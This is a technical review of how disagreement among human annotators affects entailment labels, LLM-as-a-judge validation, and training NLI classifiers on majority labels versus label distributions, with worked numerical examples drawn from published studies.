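More votes give a better estimate of what most people think, but most people may be wrong. Chew and colleagues separate the errors that averaging removes from those it doesn't. They describe annotator i's label for item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The true label is μ_j. The other terms are an error caused by the item itself (β_j), the annotator's stable tendencies (ρ_i) and passing lapses (σ_ijt). For example, an annotator without medical knowledge might consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can make fractures more likely, while a distracted one might once wrongly reject the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. Labels are categories, so adding errors to them is a simplification, but it shows what happens when more people label an item. If the errors are independent of one another,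 the variance of the average error for n annotators is

Var(β) + [Var(ρ) + Var(σ)] / n

If each of the three variances is 1, the total is 3 for one annotator, 1.4 for five and 1.02 for a hundred. It never falls below 1, because the same β_j affects everyone who labels the item. Asking one person a hundred times reduces only the variance from passing lapses, leaving a total of 2.01. Personal tendencies cancel only if they go in different directions. If the annotators' shared training made them all too lenient, that leniency stays in the average.

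Adding voters can even make a shared mistake more likely. Suppose a summary gets one digit of a resolution number wrong, as in the example from TofuEval, and each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing. A majority vote will miss the error 68% of the time with 5 annotators, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. If each annotator had a 60% chance of noticing, the majority would catch the error at those same rates.

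*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows what human labels can reveal about accuracy when nobody can observe the truth. Two people who are both right agree. If one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the rate at which people agree, A, is at least the square of their average accuracy, so their average accuracy is at most √A. In the example it is at most 88.9%, though it could be far lower if people often agree on wrong answers. This bound applies to the average accuracy of people, not to the accuracy of models.

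Xu and colleagues derive a lower limit on a model's accuracy. A model is at least as accurate as its rate of agreement with the majority label, provided that it doesn't share people's mistakes too often. Specifically, when the majority label is wrong, the model must be at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.

Whether this condition holds makes a large difference. Suppose the majority label is right for 90 of 100 items, and consider two models that are each right on 88 of those 90:

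| | Wrong majority labels it corrects | Wrong majority labels it repeats | Score against the majority label | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 91% | 95% |
| Imitative model | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% | 89% |

The imitative model scores six points higher even though it is six points less accurate. A developer who used the majority label as a training reward would push the model toward people's shared mistakes. This is the most serious way labels can limit oversight, because the problem does not show in the model's score. Models that learn from human labels are also the most likely to break the condition.

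Xu and colleagues call a model superhuman if the lower limit on its accuracy is above the upper limit on people's, with an allowance for the size of the test set. They conclude that, under their assumptions, some sentiment and NLI models were very probably superhuman by 2021. In the worked example, a perfect predictor of the majority would score 93.6% against five-vote labels, compared with a human upper limit of 88.9%. It would count as superhuman with 10,000 test items but not with 1,000, because the allowances for the smaller set would reduce its lower limit to 89.8% and raise the human upper limit to 91.0%.

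### When readers are the only standard

Under the working definition of entailment, the correct answer is whatever readers typically infer, so the limit on factual accuracy disappears. A "superhuman" entailment model is one that predicts the typical reader's answer better than a single reader does. That is useful, but it doesn't mean the model detects something in the text that readers in general miss.

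The other three quantities still matter, though in different ways:

- **Agreement between two people** limits only a model that imitates a random person. It doesn't limit one that always gives the most popular label.
- **The best score against one person's label** is a real limit whenever a developer has only one label for each item. In the worked example, no model can be expected to score above 85.5%, however good it is.
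- **The majority label** can in principle be matched every time. In practice, the limit is how well a few votes identify it. An evenly split pair has no majority to find.

All three depend on who the readers are. Suppose 40% of the raters of the ferrous sulfate pair are chemists who choose entailment, and the other 60% don't recognise the formula and choose neutral. A model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 60% of the raters, but one given data on which raters are chemists can match all of them. So part of the seemingly unavoidable limit may just reflect missing information about the rater.

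Under Korman and colleagues' definition, entailment depends on what readers would be justified in inferring, so facts matter again. Some judgments about support are factual. Anyone can check whether a summary has the right resolution number, for example, so more careful annotators should agree on it. Other judgments depend more on how strictly people read, such as whether "the ayes have it" is enough to support the claim that a vote was unanimous.

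### Checking automated judges on contested items

Developers often use a language model as a judge in place of human raters. They usually check the judge by comparing its answers with human labels, and it may seem good enough if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. In the worked example, that standard would be 78.9%.

A judge can pass this test while making many clear mistakes. For example, a judge might give the majority's answer on every item except half of those with a 70/25/5 split, where it gives the second most popular answer. It would still match a random person 81% of the time, even though it contradicts a 70% majority on a tenth of all items. The best possible score, 85.5%, is a better standard. Scoring each level of disagreement separately would also show where the judge goes wrong.

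The labels may also mislead when people consider more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most studies make raters choose one answer anyway. The instructions for ChaosNLI, for example, told annotators who felt uncertain to "just choose the best category". The 50–50 vote on the parachute pair could therefore come from two groups with opposing views, or from 100 people who all found both answers acceptable.

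An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models how people's views turn into labels:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of people who hold each possible set of reasonable answers. E adds the effect of careless mistakes, and F describes how people choose when they find several answers reasonable but may give only one. O is the resulting share of each label.

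Suppose 30% of people think only "supported" is a reasonable answer, 30% think only "unsupported" is, and 40% accept both. If a quarter of this last group choose "supported" when they have to pick, "supported" gets 40% of the labels (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25). It would also get 40% in a population where 40% accept only "supported" and 60% accept only "unsupported". But 70% of people in the first population consider "supported" reasonable, compared with 40% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't in general distinguish such cases, even if nobody makes careless mistakes.

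This can make a judge look worse or better than it is. In the first population, "unsupported" is the majority label, so a judge that answers "supported" counts as wrong even though most people would accept its answer. Another judge could match the majority label only because it shares people's habit of choosing "unsupported" when in doubt.

Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, comparing the usual way of selecting a judge with one that lets raters mark every answer they find reasonable. The judges selected in the usual way performed up to 31% worse, though the typical gap was smaller.

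In the simulations that Guerdan and colleagues ran for the earlier version, forced choices mattered more than careless mistakes, even when raters made such mistakes 30% of the time. The mistakes affect only the human labels, so they tend to lower every judge's score without changing which judge ranks first. But people and judges can have different habits when forced to choose between two reasonable answers, and those differences can put the wrong judge first.

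In the simulation, decisions based on one rating per item also contradicted the population's view on 30% of items. This is about twice the 14.5% in the worked example, probably because the simulated people were much more divided. The simulation drew their views at random, so clear agreement was no more likely than any other split.

In a case study on toxic comments, the comparison between AI judges depended on what human raters meant by their answers. The data didn't distinguish between "not toxic" and "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of the people who gave one of these answers would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges. If 30% would have, it made the same decision as people on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small did so on 84%. Raising the assumed share from zero to 5% doubled the estimated number of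 toxic comments. The true share is unknown because nobody had asked the raters.

Their main remedy is to give raters an option for every view they might hold, such as "maybe" for people who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings without it.

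## Can stricter rules remove the disagreement?

Stricter rules can raise agreement a great deal, sometimes by settling a question that the instructions left open. Some researchers see disagreement as a sign of poor instructions. They think two careful annotators who label a pair differently are usually answering slightly different questions, and that clearer rules would bring them together. But rules can also raise agreement by overruling a reading that annotators would otherwise defend, and then the higher agreement doesn't make the labels any better.

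### Precise rules or natural judgments

The argument over stricter rules dates from the first entailment challenge, whose organisers called their own definition "clearly not mature yet". In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch called for a more precise task. They wanted to limit how much world knowledge annotators could use, and to have them mark different kinds of inference separately. One kind is conversational implicature. Readers conclude from "most of the passengers survived" that some died, because a writer would normally say so if everyone had survived. Another is conventional implicature, which comes from the meaning of a particular word. In "Even the judge laughed", the word "even" suggests that the judge was unlikely to laugh. Neither implicature is strictly an entailment, but the challenge's definition did not distinguish among the three.

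Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that language technology should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. He wanted a task that untrained annotators would find natural, and he objected to experts prescribing which inferences a context allows. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the dispute as one between a precise task that may be impractical and a natural task that may be ill-defined. The two sides never agreed, but later datasets mostly followed Manning's approach. The crowdworkers who labelled SNLI and MultiNLI relied on brief instructions and their own sense of what follows.

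### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction for labelling in general. In prescriptive annotation, annotators all apply one belief set out in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they give their own views and researchers record the differences. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

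They tested the effect on agreement by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Further guidance | Two annotators agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
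| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In an experiment on labeling hate speech, detailed guidelines cut disagreement from about 26% to 6%. A short definition made no difference, and people who had only the definition disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal opinion. The instructions for SNLI and MultiNLI are closer to the short definition, so fuller rules might reduce disagreement there too. But labeling hate speech is a different task from judging entailment, and the experiment measured only whether people agreed, not whether the guidelines defined hate speech well.

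Somebody has to draw that line, and the choice can exclude minority views. Written guidelines at least let outsiders see the choice and challenge it. They can also become very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Even long guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment.

Prescriptive annotation also makes disagreement easier to interpret. If everyone should apply the same rule, a disagreement means somebody misapplied it or the rule is unclear. But annotators usually record only their label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they also record which guidelines they used for each item. If two annotators give different labels and cite different rules, the guidelines probably conflict. If they cite the same rule, they must be applying it differently.

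### Tighter definitions of entailment

*Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-year attempt to label entailment by detailed rules. The researchers used SICK, a set of 9,927 sentence pairs derived from picture captions. The original crowdworkers had received a short example of each label but no guidelines. Five logic-based programs confirmed the original labels of about two-thirds of the pairs, and the five researchers labelled the other 3,138 by hand. They began with 345 practice pairs, discussed every pair they disagreed on, and added a rule when they needed one. Their rules eventually covered 15 problems.

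Some of the rules worked. For example, the researchers assumed, as in SNLI, that both sentences describe the same event, which makes "A woman is walking" contradict "A man is walking". Other pairs remained ambiguous. People can disagree about whether a big wave is a huge wave, and a team playing football is playing soccer in Europe, but probably not in the United States. Kalouli and colleagues concluded that no guidelines, however specific, would completely remove such disagreements, because annotators have to choose between strict logic and common sense.

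The researchers therefore allowed two labels for each pair, one for a strict logician and one for an ordinary reader. The two labels differed on 307 of the 3,138 pairs, or about 10%. In the practice set, every pair with two different labels was among the 91 that had one of the listed problems, and the other 254 pairs needed only one label.

Researchers still disagreed when they applied strict logic. Fleiss' kappa for the strict labels was only 0.635 on the hand-labelled pairs. Given how common each label was, this implies that any two researchers typically disagreed on roughly a quarter of these pairs. The pairs were harder than average, since the programs had failed to settle them. Kalouli and colleagues don't report a kappa for their earlier single-label rules, so we can't tell from their results whether separating the two standards improved agreement.

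A smaller test suggests that untrained people can separate them too. Crowdworkers labelled 100 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI twice, once as a judge in court and once as a person on the street. On 38 pairs, the most common label was neutral for the judge and entailment for the person on the street. On 45, it was the same for both.

In one of the 38 pairs, the premise is that most of the magazine *Slate* will not appear next week, the last of its three traditional summer weeks off. The hypothesis is that it won't be published much this summer. In ChaosNLI, 62 annotators chose entailment, 31 neutral and 7 contradiction. Kalouli and colleagues infer that the 62 were reading loosely and the 31 strictly. That is plausible, but nobody asked those annotators how they were reading, and the reported results of the crowd test don't include how closely people agreed when they took the same role. The researchers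 estimate that collecting both labels takes about one and a half times as long as collecting one.

### Higher agreement can make a worse signal

Another example from Kalouli and colleagues shows a possible drawback of strict rules. The premise is "A man is cooking a breaded pork chop", and the hypothesis is that he is frying it. They expect most people to accept this, because people usually fry breaded food. Suppose 75 of 100 readers choose entailment and 25 choose neutral. Two random readers would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and the labels would have an entropy of 0.81 bits.

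If a new rule bars annotators from using knowledge from outside the text, all 100 choose neutral because the premise doesn't mention frying. Agreement rises to 100% and entropy falls to zero, but the label now excludes an inference that three-quarters of readers would make.

The rule has made the labels more reliable, meaning that different annotators give the same one. Whether it has made them more valid depends on what the developer wants to measure. The old procedure was better for predicting what readers will take from a text. A majority of five votes would have been entailment 90% of the time, which is the correct answer under the working definition of entailment. A hospital that wants every detail in a summary to come from the patient's record would prefer the strict rule. Agreement can't be used to choose between them, because a rule to label every pair neutral would also produce perfect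 agreement.

A model tends to learn the standard its annotators used. Kalouli and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa separately on strict and common-sense labels, then tested each version on 149 pairs whose strict and common-sense labels differed. Each version matched 50% of the labels of the kind it was trained on. The strict version matched 38% of the common-sense labels, and the common-sense version matched 36% of the strict ones. A developer who tightens the rules to raise agreement will therefore also change which inferences an automatic checker trained on those labels accepts.

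### Rewriting the statement or changing the labels

A developer can also rewrite an ambiguous statement so that it has only one reading, instead of telling annotators which reading to choose. Jayaweera and Dorr propose a system that detects ambiguous pairs and writes out each plausible reading before labeling them. For example, "A person is folding a sheet" would become one premise about bed linen and another about paper. The hypothesis "The person is folding a piece of paper" follows only from the premise about paper.

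Jayaweera and Dorr argue for this approach but don't measure how much it would raise agreement. It should work best for words with clearly separate senses. It is harder to apply to one of their own examples, where the premise is that an organisation "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when a new building opens, and the hypothesis is that the organisation already has a waiting list. Adding "from its waiting list" to the premise would end the disagreement, but only by stating the conclusion that annotators were supposed to judge.

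Rewriting also changes what people are judging. Someone checking an AI's summary needs a verdict on the sentence the AI wrote. People may all agree about a clearer version while the original still misleads half its readers.

Kalouli and colleagues first handled the sheet pair with a simpler rule, to choose whichever sense makes the two sentences match. Everyone would then choose entailment. But under the same rule, a summary that mistook bed linen for paper would pass. Dropping difficult pairs is easier still, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Jayaweera and Dorr note that when researchers relabelled data from the first entailment challenge, judges agreed on only 91% of the pairs that remained after filtering.

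An extra label such as "ambiguous" lets annotators report the problem without changing the original statement, as the added categories in VeriGray do. But annotators then have to agree on when the new label applies, and even the linguists who looked for ambiguity in meeting summaries often disagreed about where it occurred.

Annotators also have to notice that other people might read the text differently. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked crowdworkers to predict whether others would agree with their labels. One task was to decide whether a sentence states that a person lived or died in a particular place, and the workers' predictions had a balanced accuracy of 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other task was to detect sarcasm in product reviews, and the predictions were no better than chance. Fewer than 1% of workers predicted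 substantial disagreement on either task. An "ambiguous" label would probably miss many disputed items, because a reader who sees only one meaning has no reason to use that label.

Merging two labels can raise agreement more easily. Some datasets combine neutral and contradiction into "not entailed". This would make the vote unanimous on the ChaosNLI pair about the men at a bar, where 56 annotators chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral. It wouldn't reduce disagreement on the parachute pair, where annotators split between entailment and neutral. A checker trained on the combined label also couldn't distinguish statements the source contradicts from statements it neither supports nor contradicts.

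### Discussion among annotators

Schaekermann and colleagues also studied which disagreements people can resolve by talking. In their main experiment, 316 crowdworkers first labelled texts alone. A program then put them into groups of three in which one person had disagreed with the other two. Each group argued in a text chat over two rounds and could highlight passages as evidence. Each person then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable", an option meant to reduce the pressure to agree. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label and it was one of the original two. Some people dropped out, which left 308 discussions to analyse, a third of them between only two people.

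Every group started out divided, so the analysis looked at what affected whether they agreed by the end. Groups resolved fewer cases when their members blamed a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. In the statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about a quarter as high when everyone blamed a vague definition as when nobody did (e^−1.45 = 0.23). When everyone called it a matter of taste, the odds were about a ninth as high (e^−2.16 = 0.12). However, members gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

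People said discussion helped when someone had overlooked a detail or made a false assumption, or when the written definition answered the question. One worker explained, "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn." Another, whose group had not agreed, wrote, "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm."

The guidelines for the task about places had a rule much like the one in the pork chop example, telling workers not to draw inferences from missing information. Even so, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement, and 24% still blamed it after the discussion. Real annotators don't all follow such a rule perfectly, as the imaginary ones did.

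Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate as well as more uniform. But some of the agreement may have come from people giving in. Groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. Workers also had a reason to converge, because they could earn 50 cents for each case on which the whole group chose the correct answer. Some of the gain in agreement in VariErr may also have come from people giving in.

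Discussion also makes people's final labels less independent. If one confident person persuades two others of a mistake, their three matching labels provide no more evidence than one. Saving the original labels along with the final ones would let a developer see how the agreement came about.

### Expert adjudication

A developer can also ask an expert to decide disputed cases. This leaves one label per item, so the disagreement disappears from the dataset whether or not the expert is right. Expert review raised kappa from about 0.40 to 0.73 for the linguists who looked for ambiguity, but the experts had seen the linguists' answers.

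Experts may also dispute each other's decisions. Kalouli and colleagues describe earlier attempts to correct SICK by hand. After one team corrected part of it, another examined the roughly 400 pairs whose labels had changed and found problems with about 100.

In the later relabelling, the strict label differed from the crowdworkers' label on 1,176 of the 3,138 pairs (37%). For 699 of these pairs, the label changed from neutral to contradiction. In one pair, the premise describes a group of people walking on a beach, and the hypothesis describes the same group sitting on it. That is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same moment, as the researchers' rules assume, but the crowdworkers had no such rule. Many of the new labels probably reflect this difference in instructions rather than more careful reading.

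### More raters or more items

Whatever the rules, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more labels per item and more items. Suppose that 1,000 labels are available to estimate how often readers consider an AI system's statements supported. Half of the statements are easy, with 95% of readers calling them supported. The other half divide people, with 55% calling them supported. If m people label each of n statements, the variance of the estimated average is

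(V_items + V_raters / m) / n = (m × V_items + V_raters) / 1,000

V_items is the variance across statements in the share of readers who accept each one, here 0.04. V_raters is the average variance of individual votes on the same statement, here 0.1475. The table shows the resulting standard error and the chance that a majority vote matches the label most readers would choose.

| Statements × raters | Standard error of the average | Right majority, easy statement | Right majority, divided statement |
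|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 points | 95% | 55% |
| 200 × 5 | 1.9 points | 99.9% | 59% |
| 10 × 100 | 6.4 points | Nearly 100% | 82% |

One rater per statement is always best for estimating the average, because the variance grows with the number of raters per statement. Using five raters doesn't improve the majority labels much either.

Repeated labels are more useful for identifying statements that divide people, which is impossible with one label each. With five labels, flagging statements with a three-to-two vote catches 61% of the divided ones and wrongly flags 2% of the easy ones. With 20, flagging statements with fewer than 16 matching votes catches 98% of the divided ones and wrongly flags 0.3% of the easy ones. A sensible compromise is to collect a few labels for every statement and many more for the close cases, which is roughly how ChaosNLI was made.

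The best choice for training is harder to calculate, because a model can combine evidence from similar items. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, a model outperformed individual annotators even though each training item had only one label. A developer who wants a majority label may therefore do better to spend the budget on more items rather than more labels per item.

Measuring how people divide on a particular item takes far more annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture requires dozens or even hundreds per item, and they cite a study of toxic language that used 641 annotators but only 15 posts. At five labels per item, the 464,500 labels in ChaosNLI would have covered 92,900 items instead of 4,645.

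Some developers use active learning to get more from their labeling budget. A program chooses the next items to label, often those the model is least certain about. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that the usual version assumes each item has one true label and that annotators always provide it. They suggest choosing the annotators as well as the items, and allowing a label to be a distribution. Without such changes, the program could keep choosing pairs like the parachute one and treat each annotator's answer as the true label.

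## Should a model that judges entailment learn one label or a distribution?

Most developers who have several labels per pair merge them into a majority label. Perspectivism is the view that developers should instead keep the differing annotations and model them. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty treated disagreement as a signal in their 2015 "Crowd Truth" framework, and Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022, as Gruber and colleagues recount.

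*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item, then either merge them, for example with a vote that gives reliable annotators more weight, or refuse to merge them. One weak method collects at least 12 votes and discards the item unless the majority is statistically significant. With 12 votes, the usual two-sided 5% test requires a majority of at least 10, so the method would discard about 91% of items on which the population splits 60/40.

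Strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training and evaluation. Basile and colleagues argue that this preserves minority views and information about borderline cases, even in fields that seem objective. They cite a kappa of 0.25 for agreement among pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides. But a slide has a correct grade, and keeping all the labels doesn't show which pathologist was right. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that strong perspectivism costs more, complicates evaluation and keeps careless labels along with thoughtful ones.

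### Four ways to train on the same votes

An NLI classifier gives each label k a probability q_k. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between those probabilities and a target p:

loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

Suppose three of five annotators label a pair entailment and two label it neutral. A developer can use their votes in four ways:

- **Majority label.** The pair appears once, with a target of 100% entailment.
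- **One example per vote.** The pair appears five times, three times as entailment and twice as neutral.
- **Label distribution.** The pair appears once, with a target of 60% entailment and 40% neutral.
- **One output per annotator.** The model reads the pair once, and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label.

The table shows the loss under the first three methods if the model gives entailment the probability on the left and neutral the rest.

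| Probability of entailment | Majority label | One example per vote | Label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 3.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 4.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.24 | 1.85 |

The majority label rewards ever greater confidence, while the other two methods penalise it beyond 0.60. Those two have the same optimum. If n_k of an item's m annotators chose label k, the losses for the separate votes add up to

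−Σ n_k log q_k = m × (−Σ (n_k / m) log q_k)

which is m times the loss for the label distribution. When every item has the same number of labels, this multiplies the loss for the whole dataset by a constant and leaves its minimum where it was. When the numbers differ, an item with 100 votes counts 20 times as much as an item with five, and a model that can't fit every item exactly will favor the first.

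Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, show why the minimum falls at the annotators' own split. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the target plus a second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The model can't change the entropy of the target distribution p, and the KL divergence is zero only when the model's distribution q equals p, so cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model reproduces the label distribution. Basile and colleagues describe training on one example per vote as the easiest strong method, but a table in the same paper lists it as weak. Training this way gives the same average loss as training on the label distribution, which they count as strong, and this supports the "strong" classification.

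A majority label doesn't show whether annotators disagreed about a pair, but a model can recover a little of that information from similar pairs. If 60% of annotators would choose entailment on each of many pairs that the model can't tell apart, a majority of five votes would favor entailment on 68% of them. The model would then learn a probability of 0.68. With 100 votes per pair, it would learn about 0.97. Taking the majority of more votes therefore makes the model more overconfident. Training on one label per pair, each from a random annotator, would teach it the correct 0.60.

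### Do ordinary classifiers match human disagreement?

Classifiers already produce probabilities, which might reflect human disagreement without special training. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by training the language model BERT on the ordinary labels of each of their five datasets. They converted their slider ratings into labels and compared the share of ratings for each label with BERT's probability for it. They used only the 289 pairs on which BERT's top label matched both the published label and the majority label from the new ratings.

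The cross-entropy was 0.37, but it would have been 0.03 if the human labels had been drawn at random from BERT's probabilities. (Both figures are probably KL divergences, because with an average of 39 labels per pair, sampling noise alone would give a KL divergence of about 0.03.) BERT's confidence also depended more on the dataset than on the individual pair. BERT usually put nearly all the probability on one label in SNLI, but spread it over several in the news passages from the second entailment challenge.

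Nie and colleagues compared nine models with the 100 votes per pair in ChaosNLI, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. This compares both distributions with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

The KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose, but the Jensen-Shannon distance has an upper limit. That limit is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.83 with natural logarithms, which Nie and colleagues appear to have used.

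On the SNLI pairs, the best model's distance from the human votes was 0.22. The distance was 0.38 for a rule that gives every label a probability of one-third, and 0.06 for the second crowd of 100 people. On the MultiNLI pairs, the same rule had a distance of 0.30, and all nine models did slightly worse.

A model can have a low Jensen-Shannon distance from human judgments and still choose the wrong label. Suppose people split 60/40 between entailment and neutral. A model that is certain of entailment has a distance of 0.40, while one that predicts 40/60 has a distance of only 0.14, even though its top label is wrong. Nie and colleagues found a similar mismatch on MultiNLI, where the base version of BERT had the best distance of the nine models but the second-lowest accuracy.

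A low average distance between a model's predictions and the human label distributions doesn't show that the model can tell which pairs are contested. If half the pairs in a test split 90/10 and the other half 60/40, a model that predicts 75/25 every time has an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.13 (using natural logs). A better test is whether the model's predictions have higher entropy on the pairs where the human labels do. Even a model that passes both tests may have learned people's mistakes along with their valid readings.

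### Training on label distributions

The most direct evidence on entailment comes from *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli further trained DeBERTa, a language model already trained on other NLI datasets, on 2,179 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes. Some versions learned the majority label for each pair, and others learned the full distribution of votes. Kohli then tested them on 467 other pairs.

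The study also tried two cheaper ways to make a model less confident. Label smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority label during training and spreads it evenly over all the labels. Temperature scaling divides a finished model's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities:

q_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the raw score for label k. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident without changing the top label.

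| Method | Matches the majority label | KL divergence from human votes | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Majority label, then temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.212 | 0.49 |
| Majority label with 20% smoothing | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Label distribution | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Training on the distribution of human labels did not reduce accuracy (the small gain could be chance), and it made the model much better at predicting which pairs people would disagree about. The model's entropy explained about 41% of the variation in human entropy, compared with 24% when it was trained on majority labels. The 20 features of sentence structure that Choi tested explained only 5%.

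Smoothing improved the average match, but it applies equally to every pair. The heaviest smoothing did better than the label distribution on the most contested third of the pairs, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but far worse on the least contested third, with 0.265 against 0.121.

The KL comparison favors the model trained on distributions, because that model was trained to minimize KL divergence. The entropy correlation does not have this bias. Kohli's conclusions also held when the models were trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested on labels from the other 20.

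A common check for overconfidence would have favored the wrong model here. It compares a model's confidence with how often its top label matches the majority label, so a model that assigns 62% to a label that 62% of people chose looks underconfident. By this measure, the model trained on majority labels had an error of 0.036, and the model trained on distributions had an error of 0.098.

Ten annotators per pair were enough for 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence, but the entropy correlation required 20 to 50 annotators. A developer who wants to flag disputed claims therefore needs more labels per item than one who only wants less overconfident probabilities.

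Singh and colleagues found the same pattern with a much weaker classifier, a small network on fixed text representations. On ChaosNLI, training on distributions raised its accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% and its entropy correlation from 0.13 to 0.28. They conclude that the distribution is the correct target when annotators legitimately disagree. But some ChaosNLI labels are mistakes, so its distributions only approximate legitimate disagreement.

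In some comparisons of this kind, a gain attributed to distributions comes from better majority labels. If a developer replaces old labels with distributions from a new, larger crowd, the new majority may also correct old mistakes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects for image classifiers. On the more ambiguous of its two datasets, training on distributions added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy beyond the effect of correcting the labels. Kohli's comparison avoids the problem because both targets came from the same 100 votes.

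### Recalibration or retraining

If models trained on majority labels are mainly overconfident, correcting their probabilities after training might be enough. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this correction helps in grading the severity of cyberbullying, rather than in judging entailment. Five annotators had rated each of 9,553 Instagram comments, and all five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of them.

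Bisharat and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, one on majority labels and one on distributions. They evaluated both with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between predicted and actual shares. Five votes are only a sample of what people think, so even a model that predicted the population perfectly would score about 0.069. The last column shows how much of the gap to 0.069 each step closes.

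| Step | Brier score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Add temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Use a more flexible correction, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Fit the correction to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Train on distributions as well | 0.137 | 70% |

Recalibration alone achieved 0.150 of the total improvement of 0.157. Training on distributions was also effective, reaching 0.155 without recalibration. The two methods mostly fix the same problem, and recalibration takes fewer resources.

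The correction has only 12 parameters for the whole dataset, so it doesn't need several labels per comment. Fitting it to one label per comment gave the same score as fitting it to all five. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a model trained on single random labels learned the right average split.

The result held only partly on other datasets. On a dataset about irony, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap, and training on distributions raised this to 67%. On a dataset about abuse, the figures were 27% and 32%. On both datasets, fitting a correction to the distributions added nothing beyond temperature scaling.

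Neither training method produced a model that predicted well which comments would divide people. The correlation between the model's confidence and human disagreement was about 0.12 with either method, and the model's entropy identified contested comments barely better than chance. However, each comment had only five votes, so the entropy of those votes is a noisy measure of disagreement, which lowers any correlation with it.

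Recalibration did less for entailment. In Kohli's experiment, temperature scaling closed only 16% of the KL gap between the two kinds of training. The best temperature was about 1.05, which hardly changes the predictions. Kohli fitted it to majority labels, and a correction fitted to human distributions might have done better on KL divergence. But training on distributions added information about which pairs are contested, and a correction that treats all pairs alike can't do that. For entailment, recalibration is a reasonable first step if only the average level of confidence matters, and retraining is worthwhile if the model has to flag disputed pairs.

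### Predicting particular people

A single distribution can hide differences between groups. In the irony dataset, men and women called about the same share of items ironic, but their majority labels differed on 26% of items. Bisharat and colleagues found that a model trained on the pooled distribution matched both groups' labels slightly better than a recalibrated model trained on majority labels. It didn't narrow the gap between the groups, because it still gave everyone the same answer.

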